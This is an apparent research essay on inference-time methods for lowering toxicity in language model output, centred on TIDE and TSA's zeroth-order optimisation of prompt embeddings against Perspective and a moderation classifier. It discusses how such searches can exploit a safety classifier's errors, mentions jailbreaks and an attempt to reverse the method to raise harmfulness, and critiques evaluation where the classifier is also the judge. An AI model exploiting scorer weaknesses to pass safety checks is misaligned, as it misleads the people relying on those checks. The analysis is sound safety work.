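Suppose the expert gives a word a probability of 0.1 and the anti-expert gives it 0.4. At α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used, the word's weight falls to a sixteenth of what the main model gave it. Words that are equally common in toxic and non-toxic comments keep their weight, so the main model does not take on the general style of online comments. The training data came from a Jigsaw competition, with about 1.4 million comments for the expert and 160,000 for the anti-expert, but even 650 toxic comments had a substantial effect. The method needs only the main model's logits, and it worked with GPT-3 even though OpenAI's interface revealed just the top 100 at each step.

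RAD, short for reward-augmented decoding, comes closest to using a classifier's score directly. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, take the *k* most likely next tokens, append each one to the text so far, and have a reward model score the *k* results between 0 and 1. If ρ is the list of scores, the software draws the next token from

softmax( *z* + βρ ),

which multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(β × score) and rescales. The formula has the same shape as the ideal distribution, but with the score of an unfinished text where the average over all endings should be.

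To make such scores meaningful, Deng and Raffel trained their reward model, a small GPT-2, to predict the final human label of a comment from every opening stretch of it, with more weight on longer stretches. The reward model reads only from left to right, so it can reuse its computations for earlier tokens. It therefore adds little computation if the main model is much larger. Generation with the reward model took 3.4 times as much computation as without it for GPT-2 Large, but only 3% more for a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

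SASA, from Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, dispenses with the second model. The researchers ran labelled toxic and non-toxic texts through the main model and recorded its internal representation *g* of each one. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages for non-toxic and toxic texts and Σ is their shared covariance matrix, a formula gives the boundary between the two groups without any further training:

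*w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2, *b* = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2.

The margin *m* = *w*ᵀ(*g* − *b*)/‖*w*‖ is the distance of a text from this boundary, positive on the non-toxic side. SASA computes the margin the text would have after each candidate token, passes these margins through a softmax to get π, and draws the next token from softmax(*z* + βπ). Ko and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best trade-off between π and KL divergence for each token, but the finished text may not be the best available. SASA needs the logits and the internal representations, so it can't be used with most models behind an API.

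### A worked example

Suppose the text so far is "My neighbour has blocked my drive again. What an" and RAD considers three candidates. The probabilities and scores are invented, and a higher score means lower toxicity.

| Next word | Original probability | Score | Probability at β = 4 | Probability at β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| annoyance | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
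| odd | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

At β = 4 the three weights are 0.50 × e^0.4 = 0.75, 0.30 × e^3.2 = 7.36 and 0.20 × e^3.6 = 7.32. Dividing each by their sum, 15.43, gives the fourth column. The insult's probability is now only about 0.05, and the two harmless words are about equally likely.

At β = 50 the software nearly always writes "odd", even though nobody would object to "annoyance". A score difference of 0.1, which could easily be noise in the reward model, multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring word by e⁵, or about 148. This value of β is realistic, since Saglam and Kalogerias show RAD and SASA at β between 50 and 100 in their comparison.

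The sentence also isn't finished after "odd". The model could continue with "little creep", and the score of the opening words can reflect that possibility only as far as the reward model has learned to predict it.

Token-level steering can also move the output far from the original model. At β = 4, this single word adds 0.52 nats of KL divergence, while best-of-4 adds at most 0.64 for a whole text. A typical word should add much less, because most word choices aren't between an insult and something milder, but the divergence accumulates from word to word and can become large in a long text.

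### Using the classifier itself or a substitute

| Method | Access to the main model | Trained component |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, best-of-n, soft best-of-n | Samples only | None beyond the classifier |
| PPLM | Hidden states and gradients | One-layer classifier on the hidden states |
| GeDi | Next-token probabilities | Language model trained with labels |
| DExperts | Logits | Two language models |
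| RAD | Logits of the top *k* tokens | Reward model for unfinished text |
| SASA | Logits and internal representations | Linear boundary, fitted by formula |

The sampling methods optimise whichever scorer the developer plugs in, so best-of-n with Perspective as the scorer lowers the Perspective score directly.

The five token-level methods optimise their own components rather than Perspective. Perspective returns a score without gradients, and scoring 20 candidates for each of 20 tokens would take 400 queries per text. It is more practical to train a substitute and keep Perspective for evaluation, as Deng and Raffel did. Sampling methods can also use a substitute, as Welbl and colleagues did with their filter.

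A substitute offers some protection, because the search doesn't select for errors that only Perspective makes. But the reward model in RAD and both models in DExperts were trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, so they probably share some of Perspective's errors. The search can also exploit the substitute's errors. If Perspective doesn't share them, the Perspective score will be worse than expected.

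### What developers use now

Research has since moved away from reweighting individual words. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DESTEIN*, argue that fluency drops quickly once the reweighting passes a certain strength, and steer the model's activations (its internal signals) instead. They had GPT-2 write 10,000 texts, used Perspective to pick the 500 most toxic, and had GPT-4 rewrite these politely. The average difference in activations between the polite and toxic versions gives a fixed vector, which the software adds to the model's activations as it writes. Perspective plays no part in generation. Steering added 14% to the running time, compared with 246% for DExperts.

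Guard models such as Llama Guard have also replaced older toxicity classifiers as the scorer in much of this work, often in combination with best-of-n. *Saffron-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-n with two more elaborate searches, using Llama Guard 3 1B to score answers from Llama 3 8B. Beam search keeps several unfinished texts and extends the most promising, and tree search also looks ahead from each one. The researchers made the task hard by fixing the first ten tokens of each answer so that the model had already begun to comply with a harmful request. For the same computation, the answers were still harmful in about 50% of cases with best-of-n, 70% with beam search and 80% with tree search.

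The elaborate searches did worse than best-of-n because they call the guard model at every step, while best-of-n calls it once per text. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained a substitute that predicts the guard's score for every possible next token in a single call, which made their search more efficient than best-of-n. GeDi had solved the same problem in a different way five years earlier.

A second approach intervenes only when a guard model flags the text. In *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the software hides the latest 40 generated tokens from the user while the guard model checks the text. If the text is flagged, the software deletes those tokens and generates new ones, up to five times. This amounts to rejection sampling on short stretches of text, except that each new attempt uses some form of steering.

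Hu and colleagues first steered every token by subtracting the logits of an uncensored version of the model, much like the anti-expert in DExperts. At full strength, this cut harmful responses from 12.3% to 6.6%, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, almost never preferred the steered answers to a reference answer. When the researchers applied the same steering only after a flag, the harmful rate fell to 4.6%, and the judge preferred the steered answers about half the time. Most text needs no correction, so steering all of it greatly reduces quality for little benefit.

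Many systems use two scorers so that their answers are helpful as well as safe. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) describes a typical pipeline. The software draws *n* answers, discards those that a guard model rates below a safety threshold, and returns the remaining answer that a separate reward model scores highest. If none remains, it returns nothing. The guard is only a filter here, so scoring far above the threshold doesn't make an answer more likely to be chosen. The optimisation pressure comes from the reward model, which may give its highest score to a harmful answer that passed the guard.

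Best-of-n has thus outlasted most of the methods meant to improve on it, perhaps partly because it has theoretical support. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that, under mild conditions on the model and the scorer, best-of-n is optimal for win rate, which is how often its output beats another in a direct comparison. The result holds only when *n* is properly tuned, and choosing *n* is still an open practical problem, according to *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026). The score keeps rising as *n* grows, even after true quality has started to fall, so a developer can't tell from the score alone when to stop drawing samples.

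## How can text be optimised when the model and the classifier can only be queried?

Best-of-n needs only samples and scores, but it keeps the prompt fixed, so it can only choose among texts that the model already tends to write. A program with the same access can also alter the prompt slightly, see how the output's score changes, and use that to choose the next alteration. This is a form of black-box optimisation, which searches for inputs that improve a function's value by querying the function, without using its gradients or internals.

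Saglam and Kalogerias's method, TIDE (Test-Time Iterative Detoxification via Embeddings), reduces toxicity by adjusting a prompt's input embeddings until Perspective gives the continuation a low score. TIDE needs no training and no second model. It relies on a zeroth-order gradient estimate, which uses function values at randomly perturbed points to estimate the direction of steepest change.

### Estimating a direction from scores

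Let *X* be the matrix of prompt embeddings and Φ(*X*) = *h*(*f*(*X*)) the score of the text that the model generates from it. The gradient of Φ can't be computed directly, because Perspective returns only a number and receives the model's output as discrete words. With the gradient, the software could lower the score by repeatedly moving *X* a small step in the opposite direction.

The obvious way to estimate the gradient is to change one number in *X* at a time. *A Unified Zeroth-Order Optimization Framework via Oblivious Randomized Sketching* (2025) traces this method to Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1952 and notes that the number of evaluations it needs grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. A 12-token prompt for Llama 3.1-8B has 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 dimensions, so estimating one gradient would require about 49,000 generated texts.

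TIDE changes all the numbers at once. It draws a noise matrix *U* of the same shape as *X*, with every entry from a standard normal distribution, and scores the text generated from *X* + μ*U*. The number μ sets the size of the perturbation. Averaging over all possible draws gives a smoothed score:

*S*(*X*) = E[ Φ(*X* + μ*U*) ].

In this average, *X* matters only through the chance of landing on each perturbed point *Z* = *X* + μ*U*. The density of *Z* is proportional to exp(−‖*Z* − *X*‖²/2μ²). Its derivative with respect to *X* is the density times (*Z* − *X*)/μ², which equals *U*/μ. The gradient of the smoothed score is therefore

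∇*S*(*X*) = E[ Φ(*X* + μ*U*) *U* ] / μ.

Nobody has to differentiate the model or the classifier. Because *U* averages to zero, subtracting Φ(*X*) inside the brackets leaves the expectation unchanged. TIDE does this and replaces the expectation with an average over *N* draws:

*g* = (1/*N*) Σ (Φ(*X* + μ*Uᵢ*) − Φ(*X*))/μ × *Uᵢ*.

The vector *g* weights each perturbation in proportion to the change in score it caused. Perturbations that raised the score move *g* towards them, and those that lowered it move *g* away, so a step against *g* should lower the score.

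### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that *X* has only two numbers, the current text scores 0.80, and μ = 0.1. The software tries two perturbations:

| Perturbation | New score | Change divided by μ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U*₁ = (1, 0.5) | 0.74 | −0.6 | (−0.6, −0.3) |
| *U*₂ = (−0.4, 1) | 0.83 | 0.3 | (−0.12, 0.3) |

The contributions average to *g* = (−0.36, 0). The software moves against *g*, so the step goes along (1, 0).

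If the score were exactly linear near *X*, these two changes would imply a true gradient of (−0.625, 0.05). The estimate is shorter than this gradient, but its direction differs by less than five degrees. Two perturbations are enough here because there are only two dimensions.

The example also shows why the software subtracts the current score. Without the subtraction, the contributions would be 7.4 × *U*₁ and 8.3 × *U*₂, which average to (2.04, 6.0), so the step would go mostly in a direction that hardly affects the score. Both versions would give the same step with unlimited perturbations, but with only a few, the subtraction removes a lot of noise.

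### The choice of μ and N

A larger *N* makes the estimate less noisy, but each additional perturbation requires another generated text and another classifier query. Increasing μ averages the score over a wider region, which steadies the estimate but may hide what happens close to *X*. A small μ stays closer to the original function but magnifies chance differences between texts. With μ = 0.03, the setting for Llama 3.1-8B, a score difference of 0.02 caused only by random sampling becomes a slope of 0.67.

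Saglam and Kalogerias justify the estimate by assuming that Φ and its gradient are both Lipschitz, meaning that neither changes by more than some constant times the distance moved. Under these assumptions, the smoothed gradient differs from the true one by at most a constant times μ*D*^(3/2), where *D* is the number of dimensions. For the 12-token prompt, *D*^(3/2) is about 11 million, so the guarantee means little unless the constant is tiny. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the assumptions by querying Φ.

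At temperature zero, the assumptions almost certainly fail. The model then always picks the most likely token, so a small enough change to *X* doesn't change the text or its score. At some point the most likely token changes, and the score jumps. A function made of flat pieces and jumps isn't Lipschitz, and its gradient is zero wherever it exists. At the temperature of 0.1 used in the main experiments, the average score over many draws changes continuously, but it can change abruptly where two tokens are about equally likely.

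According to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, Gaussian smoothing turns any bounded score, even one with jumps, into a function that can be differentiated any number of times. However, μ has to be large enough for some perturbations to change the text. If none of them does, every difference is zero and *g* contains no direction. TIDE is probably better understood as sampling a region around the prompt than as measuring a slope at one point.

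### The full algorithm

For each prompt, TIDE works as follows:

1. Look up the prompt's embeddings, *X*₀.
2. Generate and score a continuation from the current embeddings and from *N* perturbed copies.
3. Compute *g* and divide it by its length.
4. Move the embeddings a distance η against this direction.
5. If the cosine similarity between the new embeddings and *X*₀ is below 0.2, pull them back to that limit.
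6. Stop if the text from the new embeddings scores below 0.5. Otherwise return to step 2, up to ten times.

Because step 3 divides the estimate by its length, η alone sets the step size, so one value of η can work for prompts whose estimates vary greatly in size. The cosine limit keeps the embeddings from drifting into regions not covered in the model's training. A limit of 0.2 is loose, since it allows an angle of up to 78 degrees. Saglam and Kalogerias found that stricter limits made the text more fluent but also more toxic.

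The threshold in step 6 mainly saves computation. It also limits how far the search can optimise against the classifier, because the software stops at the first acceptable text instead of looking for the lowest possible score. As published, TIDE doesn't check the original prompt's score before its first step, so it slightly changes the input even when nothing was wrong. This explains why it averaged 1.00 steps on BOLD, a benchmark on which the unsteered models rarely wrote anything toxic.

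### What a prompt costs

Each step requires *N* + 1 generated texts and the same number of classifier queries. The table gives the settings and the average number of texts generated for the hardest prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, calculated as the average number of steps times *N* + 1.

| Model | *N* | Average steps | Texts per prompt | Mean time | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 16 | 3.15 | 54 | 9.0 s | 3.3 s |
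| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 1.63 | 15 | 2.9 s | 2.0 s |
| Gemma 2-2B | 8 | 2.40 | 22 | 4.5 s | 2.3 s |
| GPT-2 Large | 8 | 3.17 | 29 | 4.4 s | 1.6 s |

RAD, which reweights words with a trained reward model, took about one second per prompt. TIDE took up to nine seconds on average, though Saglam and Kalogerias write that it takes no more than nine. For Llama, the mean is nearly three times the median, so some prompts must take much longer than nine seconds. These times are for continuations of only 20 tokens, and a chatbot's longer answers would take more time.

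All *N* + 1 continuations in a step can run as a single batch, which is much faster than generating them one by one, so the delay depends mostly on the number of steps. Batching doesn't reduce the number of classifier queries, though, and the researchers thank the Perspective team in their acknowledgements for raising their quota.

Higher temperatures require even more texts per step, because two texts generated from the same embeddings can get very different scores. At temperature 1.0, Saglam and Kalogerias scored eight continuations at each point and averaged their scores. With *N* = 8, this makes 72 texts per step.

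### The words stay the same

When Saglam and Kalogerias replaced each optimised vector with the nearest token in the model's vocabulary, they recovered the original prompt every time. They call the change sub-lexical because it happens below the level of words. The model receives vectors that match no token exactly, though a user would see an unaltered prompt.

In their later paper on chat models, Saglam and Kalogerias explain this by the sparsity of the vocabulary. Around 100,000 tokens are spread through a space of more than a thousand dimensions, so the region closest to any one token is large compared with the steps. In high dimensions, a random move of length *r* also goes only about *r*/√*d* towards any particular other token, where *d* is the number of dimensions per token. With *d* = 4,096, that is a sixty-fourth of the move.

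Recovering the same words is therefore a weak test of whether the prompt still has the same effect on the model, because even a fairly large random disturbance would pass it. If the model's output changes substantially, its input has changed in a way that matters, even if the nearest tokens are the same.

### TSA, the version for chat models

TIDE's experiments used models without safety training, which simply continue a text. Chat models tend either to refuse a harmful request or to comply with it, with little in between. Saglam and Kalogerias adapted TIDE to chat models and called the new method Test-Time Safety Alignment (TSA).

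The estimator and the normalised step are the same, but the objective is now the highest category score from the OpenAI Moderation API. A maximum has kinks where one category overtakes another, which breaks the second smoothness assumption. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest a smooth substitute but don't use it, because they found that the highest-scoring category stayed the same throughout each prompt's optimisation.

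TSA generates answers of 128 tokens and stops when the highest category score falls below 0.1, a threshold taken from a developer's blog post. Unlike TIDE, it checks the original answer first and does not change the prompt if that answer already scores below 0.1. With Llama 3.1, only 218 of 2,000 adversarial prompts needed optimising. If no answer passes within ten rounds, TSA returns the best embeddings it found, whereas TIDE as published returns the last ones.

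The TSA software wraps the request in the model's chat format, then adds noise to every token, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

For prompts that entered the optimisation, four of the five models needed one to about two steps on average. The smallest, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, needed about six. Average times ranged from 8 to 29 seconds per prompt, and waiting for the moderation service could take about a fifth of that time. In its main test, TSA removed every flagged answer for the four larger models, as judged by the same moderation service it optimises against.

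TIDE and TSA do not need the language model's parameters, gradients or logits, but the developer must be able to feed it arbitrary vectors in place of tokens. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this. Closed services accept only text, so neither method works with them. The methods are therefore "black-box" only if the embeddings are available. The search needs only a score from the classifier, so a local classifier would work as well as a hosted one.

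### Does the direction matter?

The number of dimensions is hard to reconcile with Saglam and Kalogerias's description of TIDE's direction as "near-optimal" under their assumptions. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) show in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* that, for an estimate made from *N* random directions in *D* dimensions (TIDE's notation), the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient averages *N*/*D*. The cosine is therefore roughly √(*N*/*D*), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This assumes that the score is close to linear near the prompt, and the estimate is usually worse if the score has jumps.

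The table applies this formula to a 12-token prompt with TIDE's published settings. The distance to a perturbed copy is about μ√*D*.

| Model | Dimensions | Cosine | Distance to a perturbed copy | Step length η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 49,152 | 0.018 | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30,720 | 0.016 | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 27,648 | 0.017 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 15,360 | 0.023 | 12.4 | 1.5 |

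A cosine of 0.018 is an angle of 89 degrees, so the step is nearly at right angles to the direction it is meant to follow. TSA's prompts are longer, and at 142 tokens, the average for the adversarial ones, the cosine for Llama with *N* = 8 is below 0.004. The perturbed copies used to choose the step also lie much further from the prompt than the step goes, about 22 times as far for Llama in TIDE.

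A step nearly perpendicular to the gradient can still be useful. If the score is close to linear, the estimate never points uphill, and small gains add up over many steps. A random step of length η moves about η/√*D* along the gradient, up or down with equal chance. The estimated step moves about √*N* times as far along it, reliably downhill. With *N* = 16, the sixteen extra texts make this movement four times as large and give it the right sign, but nearly all of the step is still perpendicular to the gradient.

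TIDE's average of three steps is surprisingly few, since theory suggests that such steps make slow progress. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, proved that this kind of method usually needs at most *n* times as many iterations as ordinary gradient descent, where *n* is the number of dimensions. That is only an upper limit, and it applies to convex functions, which TIDE's objective almost certainly is not.

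The same estimator behaves more as theory predicts on a smoother objective. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, used it to raise a model's confidence in the worked examples in its prompt. They compute this confidence from the model's probabilities without generating text, so it changes continuously with the embeddings. The optimisation took an average of about 48 steps for Llama 3.1-8B and 60 for Qwen3-4B. The stopping rules differ, since this version stops after five consecutive steps without improvement, but the difference in step counts is still large.

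Confidence rose for over 90% of the samples in that experiment, which gives some support to the estimated direction. The experiment also gives an early example of a proxy failing, because on one true-or-false task the model became much more confident but hardly more accurate.

### Repeated tries with early stopping

A simpler explanation for TIDE's speed could be that it gets several tries, and the direction in which it changes the embeddings doesn't matter. Every step produces a new text from slightly different embeddings, and the software stops as soon as one scores below the threshold. If a random change to the embeddings had a one in three chance of producing such a text, the software would need three tries on average, and 98% of prompts would succeed within ten.

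Random nudges could well succeed that often. The test prompts are known to provoke toxic text, so almost any disturbance might make the output more ordinary. Many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) also depend on particular wording or framing and may stop working when the input changes slightly.

Several published results fit this explanation, most clearly those from varying *N*. When *N* = 1, dividing by the length leaves only the random direction, with a plus or minus sign according to whether the score went up or down. The other fifteen texts in TIDE's Llama setting are meant to improve on that. Yet Saglam and Kalogerias found that TSA's scores on Llama 3.1 hardly changed between *N* = 1 and *N* = 32, and they conclude that a single perturbation can be enough. They also tested TIDE with values of *N* up to 128. The cosine should be about eleven times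 larger at *N* = 128 than at *N* = 1, but toxicity didn't fall consistently.

The stopping rule makes these comparisons less conclusive because it hides some of the benefit of a better direction. A run that needs two steps and one that needs six can both end just after passing the threshold, so the number of steps would be a better measure than the final score. On Gemma 3, a larger *N* did help TSA slightly, so the direction may help somewhat when safe answers are harder to find.

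The scores also seem to drop suddenly. With Llama 3.1-8B, 62% of the hardest prompts led to at least one toxic continuation before steering. If TIDE had lowered these scores gradually and stopped just under 0.5, the average highest score would have been about 0.3 or more, but it was 0.18. Saglam and Kalogerias report similar overshooting for TSA, which they take as a sign of a steep boundary between harmful and safe answers. A steep boundary would make small steps effective whether they were directed or random.

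When Saglam and Kalogerias reversed the method to increase harmfulness, they got no meaningfully harmful answers. They argue that safety training surrounds most prompts with a broad region of refusals, and that the estimate is mostly noise where all scores are low. Random tries in such a region would also find only refusals.

Random search has done well in a related setting. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of pretrained language models, kept the best of the resulting models and let them vote on answers. With the same training computation, this mostly matched or beat standard training methods. The share of random changes that improved a model grew with its size, and they conclude that the choice of search method matters little once good solutions are dense. Because they changed weights to improve accuracy, their result shows that good solutions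 can be dense, but not that they are dense when embeddings are changed to improve safety.

### The missing control

Neither the TIDE paper nor the TSA paper includes a random-direction control, which would keep the step length, the cosine limit and the stopping rule but draw each direction at random. If this control needed about as many steps as the original method, the gradient estimate would be contributing very little. Testing steps in the reverse direction would also be useful, because they should do worse than random ones if the estimate is informative.

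The closest thing in either paper is RESTA, one of the methods that Saglam and Kalogerias compare with TSA. It makes ten copies of the user's request, adds random noise to each copy's embeddings and chooses the opening of the answer by majority vote. With RESTA, 199 of Llama's 218 flagged answers were still flagged, even though its noise was nearly as large as TSA's perturbations. However, RESTA does not use the moderation score, so it cannot reject a bad answer and try again. This result shows that noise does little without selection by score, but noise with such selection could still account for TSA's success.

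A fair control should also allow for the number of texts each method needs. A random step needs one text, while an estimated step for Llama needs 17. TIDE uses 54 texts on an average prompt, which would be enough to try 54 random nudges. Even if each had only a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. Another natural comparison, which neither paper includes, would be ordinary best-of-n with the same number of texts, at a temperature high enough for the texts to differ.

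Researchers may be able to make a first estimate of how often undirected noise is enough without new queries. TIDE already scores every perturbed copy, so they could calculate the share that fall below the threshold. This wouldn't replace a proper control, because the copies lie further away than the steps do.

My best guess from these results is that selection among repeated tries explains most of TIDE's success on Llama, and that the search direction matters somewhat more on models with fewer safe answers nearby, but the evidence is indirect. The two explanations imply different strengths of optimisation. If TIDE mostly works by repeated tries, it resembles rejection sampling from the texts that slightly disturbed prompts produce. With one try in three succeeding, this would move the output only ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, from that distribution. A search that followed the classifier's gradient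 could move it much further and find texts that random tries would almost never produce.

### Other ways to search the input

Cheng and colleagues distinguish methods that estimate gradients from methods that only compare scores. Comparison methods usually need more queries, but they don't depend on the scale of the score. That could be an advantage with safety classifiers, because recalibrating a classifier changes the size of its score differences, and so the direction that TIDE computes, but leaves the ranking of texts unchanged.

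Evolutionary search relies on such comparisons. It keeps a group of candidates, changes them at random and carries the best forward. One version for continuous spaces, CMA-ES, draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and gradually reshapes it around the better ones. A score that jumps whenever the text changes is a rugged function. Cheng and colleagues write that CMA-ES may do better on such functions but lacks a general guarantee of convergence.

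They also describe a way to improve gradient estimates with fewer extra queries, by including the previous step's direction among those tested. This adds one query per step and can raise the cosine considerably if the gradient hasn't changed much. TIDE leaves out such improvements because Saglam and Kalogerias wanted to isolate the effect of the basic estimate.

Other methods search over the wording of the prompt, so they also work with closed services. *ExecTune* (2026) lists PromptBreeder and PromptWizard among the evolutionary and trial-and-error approaches. In methods such as Self-Refine and GEPA, a language model criticises the results and proposes a better version. *ZERA* (2025) uses a similar cycle of evaluation and refinement and is designed for tasks with few examples.

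Bayesian optimisation is useful when only a few queries can be made. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, predicts the scores of untested inputs and how uncertain those predictions are, and then tries the most promising input. This works poorly in tens of thousands of dimensions, so InstructZero, as *DRO-InstructZero* (2025) describes it, searches over a short vector instead. An open language model turns the vector into a written instruction, the closed model follows that instruction on some test examples, and the resulting score updates the statistical model.

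*PRESTO* (2025) builds on a related method, INSTINCT, which prepares a fixed list of candidate vectors. A small network predicts each candidate's score, and the software tries those with high or uncertain predictions. In both cases the closed model receives only ordinary text.

These methods were mostly developed to improve task performance, but a developer could replace the task score with a safety classifier's score. According to *ExecTune*, they generally produce one prompt for all inputs. The developer then runs the search only once, while TIDE and TSA have to repeat theirs for every input. A single prompt also has to lower the score across many outputs, so it probably can't exploit a classifier's error on one text. It could still exploit a general weakness, for example by telling the model to write in a style that the classifier tends to underrate.

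## What do low scores show when the classifier is both target and judge?

On GPT-2 Large, TIDE cut the share of hard prompts that led to toxic text from 63.9% to 0.3%, as measured by Perspective, the same classifier that TIDE searches against. The result shows that the search nearly always finds text that Perspective scores as non-toxic. Whether readers would agree depends on how often Perspective is wrong about the texts the search selects.

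Saglam and Kalogerias drew three 20-token continuations, at a temperature of 0.1, for each of the 1,199 prompts in the "challenging" subset of *RealToxicityPrompts*. The table gives their results for GPT-2 Large, and lower is better in every column. DeStein, by Li and colleagues, steers the model's activations. Toxification Reversal does too, but derives its steering direction from a pair of prompts while the model generates text.

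| Method | Toxic rate | Average maximum toxicity | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.639 | 0.591 | 0.495 | 4.13 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.621 | 0.579 | 0.481 | 4.20 |
| DExperts | 0.562 | 0.527 | 0.460 | 4.18 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.321 | 0.334 | 0.271 | 6.63 |
| GeDi | 0.250 | 0.297 | 0.245 | 7.46 |
| DeStein | 0.062 | 0.116 | 0.087 | 8.72 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.120 | 0.209 | 0.157 | 5.50 |
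| RAD, β = 75 | 0.066 | 0.159 | 0.122 | 6.25 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.046 | 0.134 | 0.102 | 7.21 |
| RAD, β = 300 | 0.006 | 0.070 | 0.058 | 19.46 |
| TIDE | 0.003 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 5.53 |

With TIDE, about four prompts still led to toxic text, compared with 55 for RAD at β = 100 and 74 for DeStein. But RAD and DeStein both had a lower average maximum toxicity than TIDE.

TIDE does well on the toxic rate because it stops searching once a continuation scores below 0.5, and the toxic rate counts prompts with a continuation above 0.5. RAD at β = 75 has the same average toxicity as TIDE and almost the same average maximum, but its toxic rate is about 20 times as high. RAD lowers the scores of most texts but leaves a few high ones, whereas TIDE checks each text and tries again if the score is too high. TIDE would stop at a text that scores 0.45, so its lead would probably be smaller if the toxic rate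 counted scores above 0.3 instead.

TIDE's advantage in fluency is more interesting. RAD at β = 50 has about the same perplexity as TIDE but scores worse on all three toxicity measures. The comparison is still uneven, because TIDE queries Perspective about 29 times per prompt on average and RAD never does. It would be fairer to compare TIDE with a version of RAD that resamples its text until it passes Perspective.

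### Other models and prompts

The results on the other three models are similar, except that Llama 3.1-8B still produced toxic text for 6% of the hard prompts.

| Model | Toxic rate | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.617 → 0.060 | 0.572 → 0.184 | 3.54 → 5.21 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.295 → 0.003 | 0.341 → 0.144 | 4.28 → 4.20 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.588 → 0.002 | 0.547 → 0.151 | 3.36 → 4.57 |

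Perplexities can't be compared across rows because each model has its own reference model. When Saglam and Kalogerias used one reference model for all of them, the unsteered perplexities rose by 23% to 58% for models outside that reference model's family.

On Llama, direct access to the judge helped little. RAD at β = 75 had nearly the same perplexity as TIDE (5.19) and a slightly higher average maximum toxicity (0.194), but its average toxicity was lower (0.150 against 0.164). Saglam and Kalogerias write that TIDE gives lower toxicity at comparable perplexity on every model and benchmark. On Llama, this is true of the maximum and the toxic rate, but not of the average.

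The two easier benchmarks are less informative because there was little toxicity to remove. On the 1,402 prompts of AttaQ, the unsteered toxic rates ranged from 1.6% to 10.1%, and TIDE reduced them all to 0.1% or below. On BOLD, no model had an unsteered rate above 1.4%.

### Results at a higher temperature

The low temperature also weakens some of the methods compared with TIDE. DExperts lowered the toxic rate only from 0.639 to 0.562 here, but in Li and colleagues' own experiments with the same model, with 25 continuations per prompt and more random sampling, it lowered the rate from 0.567 to 0.089. The different prompts probably don't explain such a large change. Saglam and Kalogerias give a likely reason in the case of SASA. At low temperature the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, so a moderate reweighting rarely changes which token is chosen.

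They therefore repeated the test at a temperature of 1.0, with 25 continuations per prompt. For GPT-2 Large, TIDE reduced the toxic rate from 0.991 to 0.000 and the average maximum toxicity from 0.912 to 0.324. Perplexity rose from 7.66 to 13.98, the highest of any method in the test. RAD at β = 100 reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.366 with a perplexity of 12.22, so it is not clear that TIDE offered the better trade-off on this model. On Qwen3-4B, TIDE reduced the toxic rate from 0.637 to 0.000 with a much smaller rise in perplexity, from 7.59 to 7.87.

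A toxic rate of zero means that none of about 30,000 continuations scored above 0.5. This is remarkable if the continuations were fresh draws from the optimised embeddings. Gehman and colleagues found that even among harmless prompts, nearly half led GPT-2 to produce at least one toxic text in 25, although they used an older version of Perspective. The stopping rule doesn't guarantee a rate of zero, because at this temperature it applies to the average score of eight continuations, some of which could exceed 0.5. The paper doesn't say whether the 25 continuations were fresh draws or texts that had already passed the check. If they had already passed, the zero would mostly reflect selection.

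### What it means to pass the judge

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why a measured rate of zero can be misleading. Suppose that 60% of a model's continuations are harmful. The classifier wrongly passes 10% of the harmful ones and correctly passes 95% of the harmless ones. The software draws continuations until one passes. The share of harmful text among the accepted continuations is then

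(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.14.

The steering has reduced the harmful share from 60% to 14%. But the share measured by the classifier is zero, because every text it is now grading has already passed the same classifier. Grading more texts would not change that figure. The calculation assumes that the software draws at random. A search that moves towards the classifier's mistakes would leave more than 14% harmful.

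Saglam and Kalogerias justify the 0.5 threshold by citing the 88% agreement between Perspective and human raters that Gehman and colleagues found. That figure comes from ordinary web documents, so it doesn't give the error rate among texts that a search has kept *because* Perspective scored them low.

### The check with Detoxify

A second classifier can find some of these errors if it makes different ones. In the example above, a second classifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes would flag 17% of the accepted texts. If it missed exactly the same harmful texts as the first but raised its own false alarms, it would flag only 4%, all of them harmless.

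Saglam and Kalogerias used Detoxify to score the continuations that TIDE had optimised against Perspective. For each model they compared TIDE with the RAD setting closest to it in perplexity. The table shows average maximum toxicity under both classifiers.

| Model | RAD setting | Perspective: TIDE / RAD | Detoxify: TIDE / RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | β = 50 | 0.156 / 0.209 | 0.114 / 0.121 |
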